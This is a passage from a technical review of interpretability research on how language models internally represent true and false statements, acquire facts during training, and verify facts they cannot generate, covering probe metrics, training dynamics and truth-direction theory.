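$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, $S$ is the scoring method, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ resembles an AUROC computed within a single question, so detecting which questions are easy doesn't raise a probe's $K$. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score from its internal activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score from its output probabilities.

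One study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, whose answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. Another language model graded the answers, with an accuracy above 99 per cent when checked by hand. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

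The probe gave the highest $K$ for every model and every type of question. On average, its $K$ was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, with gains ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". As in the calibration example, the probe ranked the answers perfectly, but its scores were not usable as probabilities. It placed both correct answers above all four wrong ones, with scores of 0.465 and 0.080, so a cut-off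 of 0.5 would have rejected both.

The main objection is that some of the measured knowledge may come from the probe rather than the model. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the prompt for P(True) contained no worked examples. Gekhman and colleagues partly guarded against this by removing test questions from the training data and, for marriages, making sure that no one in a training question was the answer to a test question. They trained mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one, so that the probe would learn to tell answers apart. Halving the training data made little difference. A linear probe with so few examples can hardly have memorised who married whom in the test set, but it could have learned general patterns, such as which kinds of company name tend to be right for a vehicle, and part of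 the 40 per cent may come from those patterns.

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output scores. In their logic task, a probe on the activations improved on the YES-NO margin by 0.076 AUROC for the 0.6-billion-parameter model but by only 0.008 for the 8-billion one. When models generated free answers, a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on new data. Neither result settles the question for factual knowledge. Deriving a conclusion from premises in the prompt differs from recalling a fact, such as the name of someone's spouse. The repair that worked on the logic task, moving the cut-off, would also leave $K$ unchanged, because it can't change how answers to the same question rank. However, the comparison in *Inside-Out* lacks a classifier given only the text of the question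 and answer, which would be the natural next control.

Recall signals need a similar control. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same question. If both predict equally well whether the first model answers correctly, the probes may be detecting how hard the question is, and their scores are not evidence that the model has special access to its own knowledge.

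There is good evidence that models rank some answers better internally than in their outputs, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. Its practical value is also smaller than the 40 per cent figure suggests. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When the candidates always included the correct answer, accuracy reached 32.0 per cent, so the model fails to generate a good part of what the probe can recognise.

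### When a representation counts as a belief

Many of these papers refer to what a model "believes". Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet before the word is useful: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on subjects where training should have made the model right. Readings of simple, well-formed statements easily meet this standard, with AUROCs above 0.95. The standard doesn't require the model to be right about everything. Herrmann and Levinstein want to establish the method on settled facts, then use it to find systematically false beliefs, so a misconception can count as a belief as long as the surrounding readings are accurate.

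Coherence is more of a problem, because it requires readings to roughly obey logic and the rules of probability, and to stay the same when a sentence changes but its meaning does not. In the graded-stability experiments, at most 0.21 per cent of statement pairs satisfied the probability constraints exactly, although the typical correction needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 per probability. The losses that Haller and colleagues found under typos and translation are more serious, and suggest that some of what looks like a belief about cities is partly tied to particular sentences about them.

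Uniformity requires one way of decoding that works across subjects. Most of these experiments did not test it, because the researchers trained separate probes for each dataset or domain. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for plain statements about cities can differ from the one for negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, but add that a more elaborate decoding method might restore it.

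The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark give evidence that models use truth directions in a narrow labelling task, and the replacement experiment on EpiStableBench gives evidence of use for retrieved answers. A general test is harder to design because accurate information helps a system that deceives as much as one that informs, so researchers can't simply check whether better representations lead to more truthful text.

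By this standard, the truth signal for simple statements in ordinary English can reasonably be called belief-like. The case for calling it that weakens as the wording becomes unusual, and nobody has shown that a single representation tracks truth across all subjects.

All four standards describe a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable during training, and they doubt that anyone yet knows what kind of stability would be desirable. A checkpoint that has just replaced the ten-per-cent story with the correct account is more accurate on that point than the previous checkpoint, but less stable.

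## How facts are stored and become retrievable during training

Before training, a network's weights hold no facts. To recall a fact dependably, the network must develop general machinery for looking facts up, store the fact itself, keep it while training on other text, and retrieve it when a question is worded differently from the text it came from. Researchers have studied these steps mostly with invented people and events, because it is nearly impossible to count how often a real fact appears in all its wordings among trillions of tokens.

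### Three phases of learning

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of made-up people. Their standard population has 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six randomly drawn attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Nothing else in the data makes Shanghai a likelier birthplace than any other city for James Frida Zhu, who was born there, so a model that reliably recalls it must have stored it.

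Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 of them in training and kept five for testing, so a good score can't come from memorised sentences. The test text always gives the name and the type of attribute first ("James Frida Zhu is a native of"), and the researchers measured the loss on the value that follows. A model that has learned which cities and universities occur, but nothing about any individual, can do no better than

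$$L_0 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6} \ln n_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of possible values of attribute $a$. The 100 possible majors, for example, contribute $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A loss below $L_0$ means that the model has stored something about particular people.

The loss fell in three phases. In a very short first phase, the model learned general statistics, such as which cities can follow "is a native of", and its loss reached $L_0$. The loss then plateaued for a long time, with recall close to zero. The model began to learn about individuals only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent design in place of attention.

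The attention layers change while the loss is flat. Earlier interpretability work found that trained transformers recall such facts in roughly three steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the last token of the name. The MLPs there act as a lookup table and add what the weights store about that person. A late attention layer then picks out the requested attribute and carries it to the position where the model predicts the answer. Backpropagation carries the error on "Shanghai" back along the same route. If the late attention layer doesn't yet attend to the name, most of the error goes to irrelevant words, and the MLPs that should store the fact receive little useful correction.

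Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation with attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, then restarted training from the same initial weights. In the new model, they replaced the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from each earlier one, with those that a reference checkpoint produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else. It learned faster when the patterns came from later in the plateau, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau altogether. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones. At that stage the reference model neglects the name and attends mainly to the words that give the type of attribute, which is enough to learn general statistics. Attention to the name then rises throughout the plateau.

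This is good causal evidence that poor attention patterns delay the learning of facts. The evidence about which circuit forms is weaker because it comes from observing where attention goes, and a layer can attend strongly to a token without that token affecting the output.

### Uneven data

Real text mentions a few people very often and most people rarely. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues drew the $i$-th person with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ everyone appears equally often, and with $\alpha = 1$ the first person appears 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population, probably because the people who appear often provide enough repetition for the network to build the recall circuit, which then works for everyone else too.

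After the plateau, the imbalance becomes a disadvantage because the rarest people take longest to learn. Uneven data therefore works better for a short run over many people, and even data for a long run over few. Training on a subset first and then on everyone can combine the two advantages. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached a recall accuracy of 94.9 per cent. Simply training on fewer people did worse. A model trained on 83,000 people recalled 97.7 per cent of their attributes, which is only 63.3 per cent of the attributes for the full population.

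### Repetition and forgetting

The effect of a single exposure is easier to measure in a larger model that is already well into training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, into the original data. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. The researchers tracked the log probability $\ell$ that the model assigned to key phrases in 1,800 test sentences.

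Each exposure raised $\ell$ almost at once, and $\ell$ then sank again as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that survives $t$ steps after the last peak is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the value before the first exposure. If $\ell$ rises from −12 to −8 and later falls to −11, a quarter of the gain is left. A model acquires a fact when new gains arrive faster than old ones fade. Verbatim repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase but also faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the two had ended up at a similar level. Forgetting followed a power law, and larger training batches made the models more resistant to it.

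An exposure raised $\ell$ no more at the late checkpoints than at the early ones, although it raised $\ell$ more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. Longer pretraining therefore doesn't seem to make a model learn facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that it helps because the model is exposed to a wider range of facts, and to each fact more often. This would also explain the poor recall of rare facts, since the small gain from one mention can fade before the next. Gains and losses were far more erratic at the early 1-billion-parameter checkpoint than at the others. A model may need a certain amount of training before it can learn facts steadily, which fits the plateau in the biography experiments.

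Forgetting is much more severe when the training text changes abruptly. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model only on new people, recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. The researchers also reproduced it in a tiny network without attention. Further training on people already in the pretraining data did not cause this collapse, so it seems to happen because new names overwrite the entries for old ones. For rarely mentioned people, this further training raised recall from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

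The same models began to give confident wrong answers about people absent from the training data as soon as they began to recall people in it. On 16,000 unseen names, the loss rose above $L_0$, so the models did worse than if they had relied on general statistics. They were still less confident about these people than about those they had learned, and a recall probe could in principle use this difference.

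### How components change role in OLMo-7B

*Probing Across Time* (2021), by Liu, Wang and others, studied what knowledge the model RoBERTa had at different points in training. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), by Müller-Eberstein and others, tracked how linguistic information emerges and shifts. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues argue that such work gives little insight into how the internal circuits change. They examined 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B between steps 5,000 and 200,000, plus the final model, using 160 facts such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*.

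Hakimi and colleagues traced each token the model predicts back through the network and kept the components whose contribution passed a threshold. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads (parts of the attention layer that work in parallel) and one feed-forward block (the MLP). They called a head "general" if it contributed to more than a tenth of all tokens in the test sentences. They also defined narrower roles for heads that pass this one-tenth threshold only on the names in a sentence, only on answers to one relation, or only on the answer to a single fact. They counted all other heads as inactive.

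Over training, the number of general heads rose from 94 to 233, the number specific to one relation from 8 to 78, and the number specific to one fact from 11 to 99. The share of heads that were active rose from 11 to 41 per cent. General heads were the most stable, and many of those active early kept the role to the end. The set of fact-specific heads changed constantly. Even between the final model and the checkpoint before it, the overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was only 0.2. Specialised heads tended to become general or inactive, but inactive heads took up specialised roles faster than others left them. Most role changes happened in the early and late layers, while layers 10 to 18 were more stable.

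The feed-forward blocks looked much steadier. Most stayed general throughout, though a number became specific to relations around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80 per cent. From the middle layers upwards, they hardly switched roles. Part of this stability comes from the method, which used a threshold of 0.9 for feed-forward blocks instead of 0.1. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, so it can keep the same role while the facts inside it change. The result therefore doesn't contradict the fine-tuning experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, in which the contents of the feed-forward blocks seemed to degrade while the attention patterns stayed the same.

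Accuracy reached 80 per cent at step 25,000 for facts about places, languages and sports, and at step 70,000 for facts about authors, directors and chief executives. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the delay to the larger number of prominent people that a model has to tell apart. How often the entities appear in text is at least as plausible a cause, since by their count those in the first group appear about 46 times as often as those in the second. The right answer also tended to rank among the leading candidates before it ranked first. For official languages, it was always in the top ten by step 5,000 but was not always first until step 20,000.

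These results cover only facts that the model eventually learned, because the researchers chose facts that the final model gets right with a probability above 75 per cent. The first checkpoint was taken after 20 billion tokens of training, so the study can't show whether a large model goes through a plateau like the one in the biography experiments.

### Stored but not extractable

A model can complete the sentence it was trained on and still fail a simple question about the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models*, using an experimental design that Zucchet and colleagues later adapted. They trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, one per person, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies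 with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet answered almost none of the test questions. Larger models (up to 682 million parameters) and more training (up to 1,350 passes over the data) did not help.

Two changes made the facts retrievable. One was to vary the biographies by writing several for each person, shuffling the sentences or repeating the full name. When only some people, the "celebrities", had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the rest. Probes suggested that variation changed how the model stored the attributes. With a single fixed biography, the activation at a person's name did not fully contain the attributes, and the model needed the preceding sentences of the biography to retrieve them. With varied biographies, a nearly linear probe could read the attributes from the name alone. A question supplies the name but not the biography, so only the second kind of storage helps answer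 it.

The other change was mixed training, in which the model processes biographies of everyone and questions about half of them from the start. It then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, or 77.7 per cent when another language model had written more natural biographies. The model first learned the answers to its training questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only later could it answer questions about people it had seen only in biographies.

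In March 2026, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, examined the internal difference between the two orders of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 invented people, either on biographies first and questions second, or on both mixed together. Both versions reproduced over 97 per cent of the biographical facts in their original format, so neither had simply forgotten them. On questions about people whose questions were not in the training data, they scored as follows:

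| Attribute, in biography order | Two-stage (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| All | 35.9 | 74.7 |

With two-stage training, accuracy is lower for attributes that appear later in the biography. Blood type is an exception, perhaps because there are only eight types to guess from. Overall accuracy is still well above the near-zero result of Allen-Zhu and Li, possibly because Llama had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text, including questions, before the experiment.

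Zhang and colleagues then trained one linear probe to read the answer from activations on questions, $W_{QA}$, and another to read it from activations on biographies, $W_{BIO}$. Two differences in accuracy separate the possible causes:

$$\Delta_{rep} = |\mathrm{Acc}(h_{QA}W_{QA}) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{BIO}W_{QA})|$$
$$\Delta_{mech} = |\mathrm{Acc}(h_{QA}W_{BIO}) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{QA}W_{QA})|$$

A large $\Delta_{rep}$ means a probe fitted to questions fails on biographies, so the model encodes the same fact differently in the two formats. A large $\Delta_{mech}$ means the two probes read the same activation differently. For the job attribute, $\Delta_{rep}$ was much larger after two-stage training than after mixed training, while $\Delta_{mech}$ was fairly small in both. Replacing the full biography with a single sentence about the job brought $\Delta_{rep}$ below 10 points even in the two-stage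 model. The long run of sentences that came before the job in training is therefore a bigger obstacle than the question form. This agrees with the 2023 probing results.

### Recognising a fact before producing it

Answering a question isn't the only way to show knowledge of a fact. A model may fail to name the capital of a country and still confirm the right city when someone proposes it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed both abilities through training. They define generation as the chance of giving the correct answer, and verification as

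$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept a correct answer}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject a wrong answer})$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a model that says yes to everything scores 0.5.

The researchers invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. One invented fact was that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned all the weights of eight models on these sentences: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). The test questions never appeared in training. To offset the models' tendency to agree, the researchers asked each verification question in two ways, once asking whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect.

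In every model, verification developed before generation. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. This gap usually closed with more training, and faster in the larger models, but in the smallest Phi-4 it remained at the end of training. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

One reason for this order is that verification only requires a choice between two words, while generation requires the right sequence of tokens from the whole vocabulary. The gradual gains that Chang and colleagues measured fit this explanation. An exposure can make the right answer far more probable, perhaps enough for the model to recognise it, and still leave it less probable than other candidates. The verification test may also have been easy because its control questions match an invented name with a real one, such as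 Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could reject those pairs and accept the trained pair without having learned which invented drug goes with which invented disease.

Next, the researchers continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts fell sharply. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then stabilised, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts before the switch. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation failed but was not a guide to verification. A researcher who tests only generation would therefore conclude that the model had lost facts it could still recognise.

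In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on sentences that all gave a new cure for the disease and never said the old one was wrong. The models switched to the new cure when asked and accepted it when someone proposed it, but they also still accepted the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is a natural result of training on text that asserts new facts without denying old ones, as most real updates do. The experiment tested only outputs, so it doesn't show whether a truth probe would also score both answers as true.

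### The same gap in frontier models

Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families, then flagship models, to find out whether the gap also exists in models trained at full scale. They couldn't control the training data, so they used facts that people write about to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The wrong answers were near misses, such as an index value up to 2 per cent off, which makes this a stricter test of verification than the one with invented facts.

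For poorly covered facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify but not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Share prices reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. Averages over the three datasets, with reasoning effort set to low, were:

| Model | Generation | Verification | Accepts correct | Rejects wrong |
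|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The difference between the first two columns overstates the gap, because guessing scores 0.5 on verification and almost nothing on generation. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest difference in the table, even though its verification score is below chance. Refusals also lower some generation scores, since several models often declined to give lottery numbers but none declined to verify them.

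Even so, a model can be useful for checking facts that it fails to recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score in 80 per cent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 per cent. If two people disagree about a score, one of them is right and the model judges each score independently, it will accept only the right score in 70 per cent of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4 per cent, both in about 10 per cent and neither in the rest.

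Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed generation. It mainly made the GPT models accept more statements, both correct and wrong. GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91 per cent of correct statements, up from 71, but rejected only 43 per cent of wrong ones, down from 54.

The researchers also tested a natural counterpart to the updates, using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had actually held that rank in a nearby week. The models rejected these claims less often than claims about a random song from the top ten, and the difference was largest for adjacent weeks. This resembles the multi-verse state but is weaker evidence for it, because a song that ranked third one week is often still near the top the next. The models may also be confusing two dated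 facts that are both true instead of retaining an outdated one.

Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2025), reported no such gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models may already have seen these popular facts often enough for the gap to close. The frontier results support this explanation only indirectly, because they use topic and year as proxies for the number of exposures. The controlled experiments added facts to already trained models, and nobody has yet run the same test during pretraining.

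### Exposure and reliability

Exposure to a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can use it. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, asked whether a model's activations separately reveal whether it has seen a fact and whether it can use it. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 155,844 questions and answers about 1,000 invented people and held back another 1,000 people. After five passes through the training data, the model answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly.

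Suslov then trained two small classifiers together. A "Knowledge Expert" takes the activation at the end of the question and predicts exposure, meaning whether the question concerns people in the training data, people held back from it, or both. A "Decision Expert" also takes the activation at the end of the model's reply, and labels the reply as reliable, questionable or without training evidence. With the standard training objective, the Knowledge Expert was right 68 per cent of the time and the Decision Expert 74 per cent. A classifier given only the text of the question and reply was right 55 per cent of the time. Exposure was much easier to detect in yes-or-no questions (about 81 per cent) than in open ones (47 per cent). A yes-or-no question already contains the proposed fact, so the activation may reflect whether the name and value belong together. Giving the Knowledge Expert direct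 access to the model's weights, where the associations are stored, did not improve its overall detection of exposure.

The experiment separates exposure from reliability less well than its design suggests. Suslov labelled a reply "reliable" if it was correct and concerned people in the training data, and the model correctly answered 798 of the 800 test questions about those people. All questions about held-back people counted as "no training evidence", and all mixed questions as "questionable". The two classifiers were therefore predicting almost the same three groups under different names, and the second did better at least partly because it also used the reply. The results also come from a single random seed, and Suslov selected the best scores after testing.

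A better test would use a model that cannot recall many of the facts in its training text. The two-stage model of Zhang and colleagues is one example. Its training text included every person's employer, but it gave the correct employer for only 16 per cent of the people it was tested on. Training the two classifiers on the activations of such a model would show whether those activations distinguish facts the model can recall from facts that only appeared in its training text.

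## Why training can separate true statements from false ones

Next-word prediction trains a network on text that isn't labelled true or false. The text contains errors, myths and lies, and predicting them lowers the loss just as predicting facts does. A network could in principle reproduce each claim at its usual frequency without representing true and false claims differently. Since probes do find an internal difference, it presumably helps the network predict text, or is a by-product of something else that does.

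### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat. A network that represents the claim about the Moon as false can give "flat" a higher probability, and so predict the page better.

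The evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, a corpus that labels each mention of an event by whether the event happened. The analysis used 71,274 mentions with a "certain" label, from 2,913 documents. Of these, 2.09 per cent were "certain-false". If such mentions fell at random, the probability that two mentions from the same document were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but the effect is small in practice. If one mention in a document is certain-false, the probability that another is also certain-false rises from about 2 to about 4 per cent.

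The larger problem is that "certain-false" marks an event that the text presents as certain not to have happened, rather than a false statement. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who describe the corpus in *MAVEN-FACT*, had annotators judge from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time, so the stop is certain-false, although the sentence about it may be accurate. The figures therefore show that reports of things that didn't happen cluster together, not that false statements do. One guideline told annotators to pass the label from an event to its preconditions, which would create some clustering by itself. The documents also come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), where outright falsehoods should be rare. The hypothesis is plausible for the web as a whole, but the corpus gives it little direct support. A proper test would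 need fact-checked claims from ordinary web pages.

### What tracking truth is worth

To study the hypothesis without the complications of real text, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy dataset. Each training example is a sequence of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. Every subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in the example are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from the set of attributes $A$. The sequences contain no cues from style, topic or source, so the network can tell whether $y'$ will be correct only by checking $y$ against what it has memorised about $x$.

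Suppose the network has memorised $g$ but ignores the evidence in $y$. Its best prediction for the last token is then

$$P(y'=g(x')) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}, \qquad P(y'=a) = \frac{1-\rho}{|A|} \ \text{ for every other attribute } a$$

and its average loss is the entropy of this distribution. A network that does use $y$ can do better. On true sequences it predicts $y'$ with certainty and pays nothing. On false ones every attribute is equally likely, so it pays $\log_2|A|$ bits, which makes an average of $(1-\rho)\log_2|A|$. As the number of attributes grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

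$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of $\rho$, which measures the uncertainty about whether the sequence is true. When half the sequences are true, tracking truth reduces the loss by 1 bit per sequence, the maximum possible. When 99 per cent are true, the reduction is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Most of that comes from the rare false sequences, where a network that always gives the memorised answer a high probability has a loss 6.64 bits higher than necessary.

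The toy example's assumption that the truth of $y$ determines the truth of $y'$ is too strong. In the same calculation with the rates from MAVEN-FACT, tracking the label would save about 0.15 bits if one certain-false mention guaranteed that the next was also certain-false. With the corpus's actual clustering, the label of one mention saves only about 0.0003 bits on another, roughly 500 times less. The saving in real pretraining is unknown, because a network can pool evidence from many statements in a long document and false claims may cluster much more strongly elsewhere on the web, but it is probably far smaller than in the toy example.

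### How a difference in length becomes a direction

The simplest version of the network has one attention layer, which averages over all the tokens so far, and no MLP. Every token has its own separate coordinates, and training changes only the value matrix $W$, which determines what each token adds to the average. After training, $W$ has roughly this structure:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

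$e$ is a token's input direction, $u$ is the output direction that raises its score as a prediction, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. All four coefficients are positive. The term $\beta_1 u_{g(x)}$ is the stored association by which "France" raises the score of "Paris". The other terms subtract "France" itself, and make "Paris" add "France" and lower its own score.

For the sequence "France Paris", the additions and subtractions cancel because the expected and received attributes are both Paris and have opposite signs, as do the two contributions for "France". For "France Rome", nothing cancels, and the sum contains plus Paris, minus Rome, plus Italy and minus France. The squared length of the sum of the two contributions is therefore smaller for a true pair by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

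A linear probe can't detect this difference yet. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", because both sums include the same four tokens. A linear probe must therefore give the two true pairs the same combined score as the two false pairs, so it can't place both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

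Normalisation, which the equations in the opening section left out, solves this problem by dividing each activation by its length. Every activation at $y$ contains a component of fixed size that marks the token's position, and this component is larger after the division when the activation is shorter. If all four coefficients are 1 and the other position terms cancel, the activation at $y$ has length $\sqrt{2}$ for a true pair and $\sqrt{3}$ for a false one. After normalisation the position component is 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one, so the network now has a truth direction, and any cut-off between these values separates the two.

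Ravfogel and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with this structure. The first is that a linear boundary separates true from false pairs at $y$ if and only if the network uses normalisation. The second is that, when the network predicts $y'$ after a true pair, the correct attribute scores higher than every alternative. After a false pair, it ties with the attribute that the network had predicted earlier, so "Tokyo" and "Paris" score equally after "France Rome Japan". The network is thus more confident when the context is true, which lowers its loss. The loss is still not as low as it could be, because the best response to a false pair is to spread probability evenly over all attributes.

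### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer network, including the embeddings and attention. The network had to learn 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99 per cent of its training sequences were true. At intervals, they fitted linear probes on a balanced set of true and false sequences.

The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, giving the correct $y'$ a probability near 1 whether the first pair was true or false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the probability of the memorised answer after a false pair began to fall. Probes stayed at chance before normalisation and succeeded after it, as the theory predicts.

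It makes sense that memorisation comes first, because a network can't detect a mismatch until it has a prediction to compare with the text. In larger models, where recall depends on MLPs and several attention layers, that prediction takes longer to form. The long delay afterwards is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that there is little to gain, since the truth direction took longer to appear when false sequences were rarer. It still appeared when only one sequence in 1,000 was false, where the gain is about 0.011 bits. But $y$ and $y'$ were still perfectly correlated in those sequences, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the correlation is weak.

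The network with fixed, averaging attention develops a truth direction even when its training data contains no false sequences, although separating true from false cannot then improve its predictions during training. The direction also works on false sequences, which the network never trained on. A likely reason is that averaging mixes $x$ and $y$ into the prediction of $y'$, where they interfere, so training builds the cancelling terms to remove them. These terms work only for matching pairs, which lets the network distinguish false pairs from true ones. The paper's gradient analysis is consistent with this explanation. In a simplified network, three large gradient steps are enough to build the structure, and nearly all of the change comes from true sequences.

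When the attention can also learn, the network can solve the task more easily by attending to $x'$ alone and ignoring the first pair, in which case it never develops a truth direction. The theorems therefore explain how a network could compute truth, but they do not depend on false statements clustering together. The evidence that clustering matters comes from the networks with trainable attention, which needed at least some false sequences to develop a truth direction.

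### From toy sequences to language models

To get closer to ordinary language, the researchers used CounterFact, a collection of simple factual assertions. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, paired sentences so that both were true or both were false, and again made 99 per cent of the pairs true. They trained small transformers with MLPs and up to nine layers on this text. The networks memorised the facts quickly, then developed a truth direction and became less certain after false sentences. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer almost perfectly separated true from false sentences about where a person works.

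However, each network learned only one relation. The signal a probe detects when a person is matched with the wrong workplace may have nothing in common with the signal for a country matched with the wrong capital. The experiment therefore does not explain why one direction works across topics, which is the most striking property of the truth directions in large models.

Tests on Llama 3 8B, a model trained on real text, used CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after true ones. Adding the difference-of-means direction, multiplied by three, to the activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

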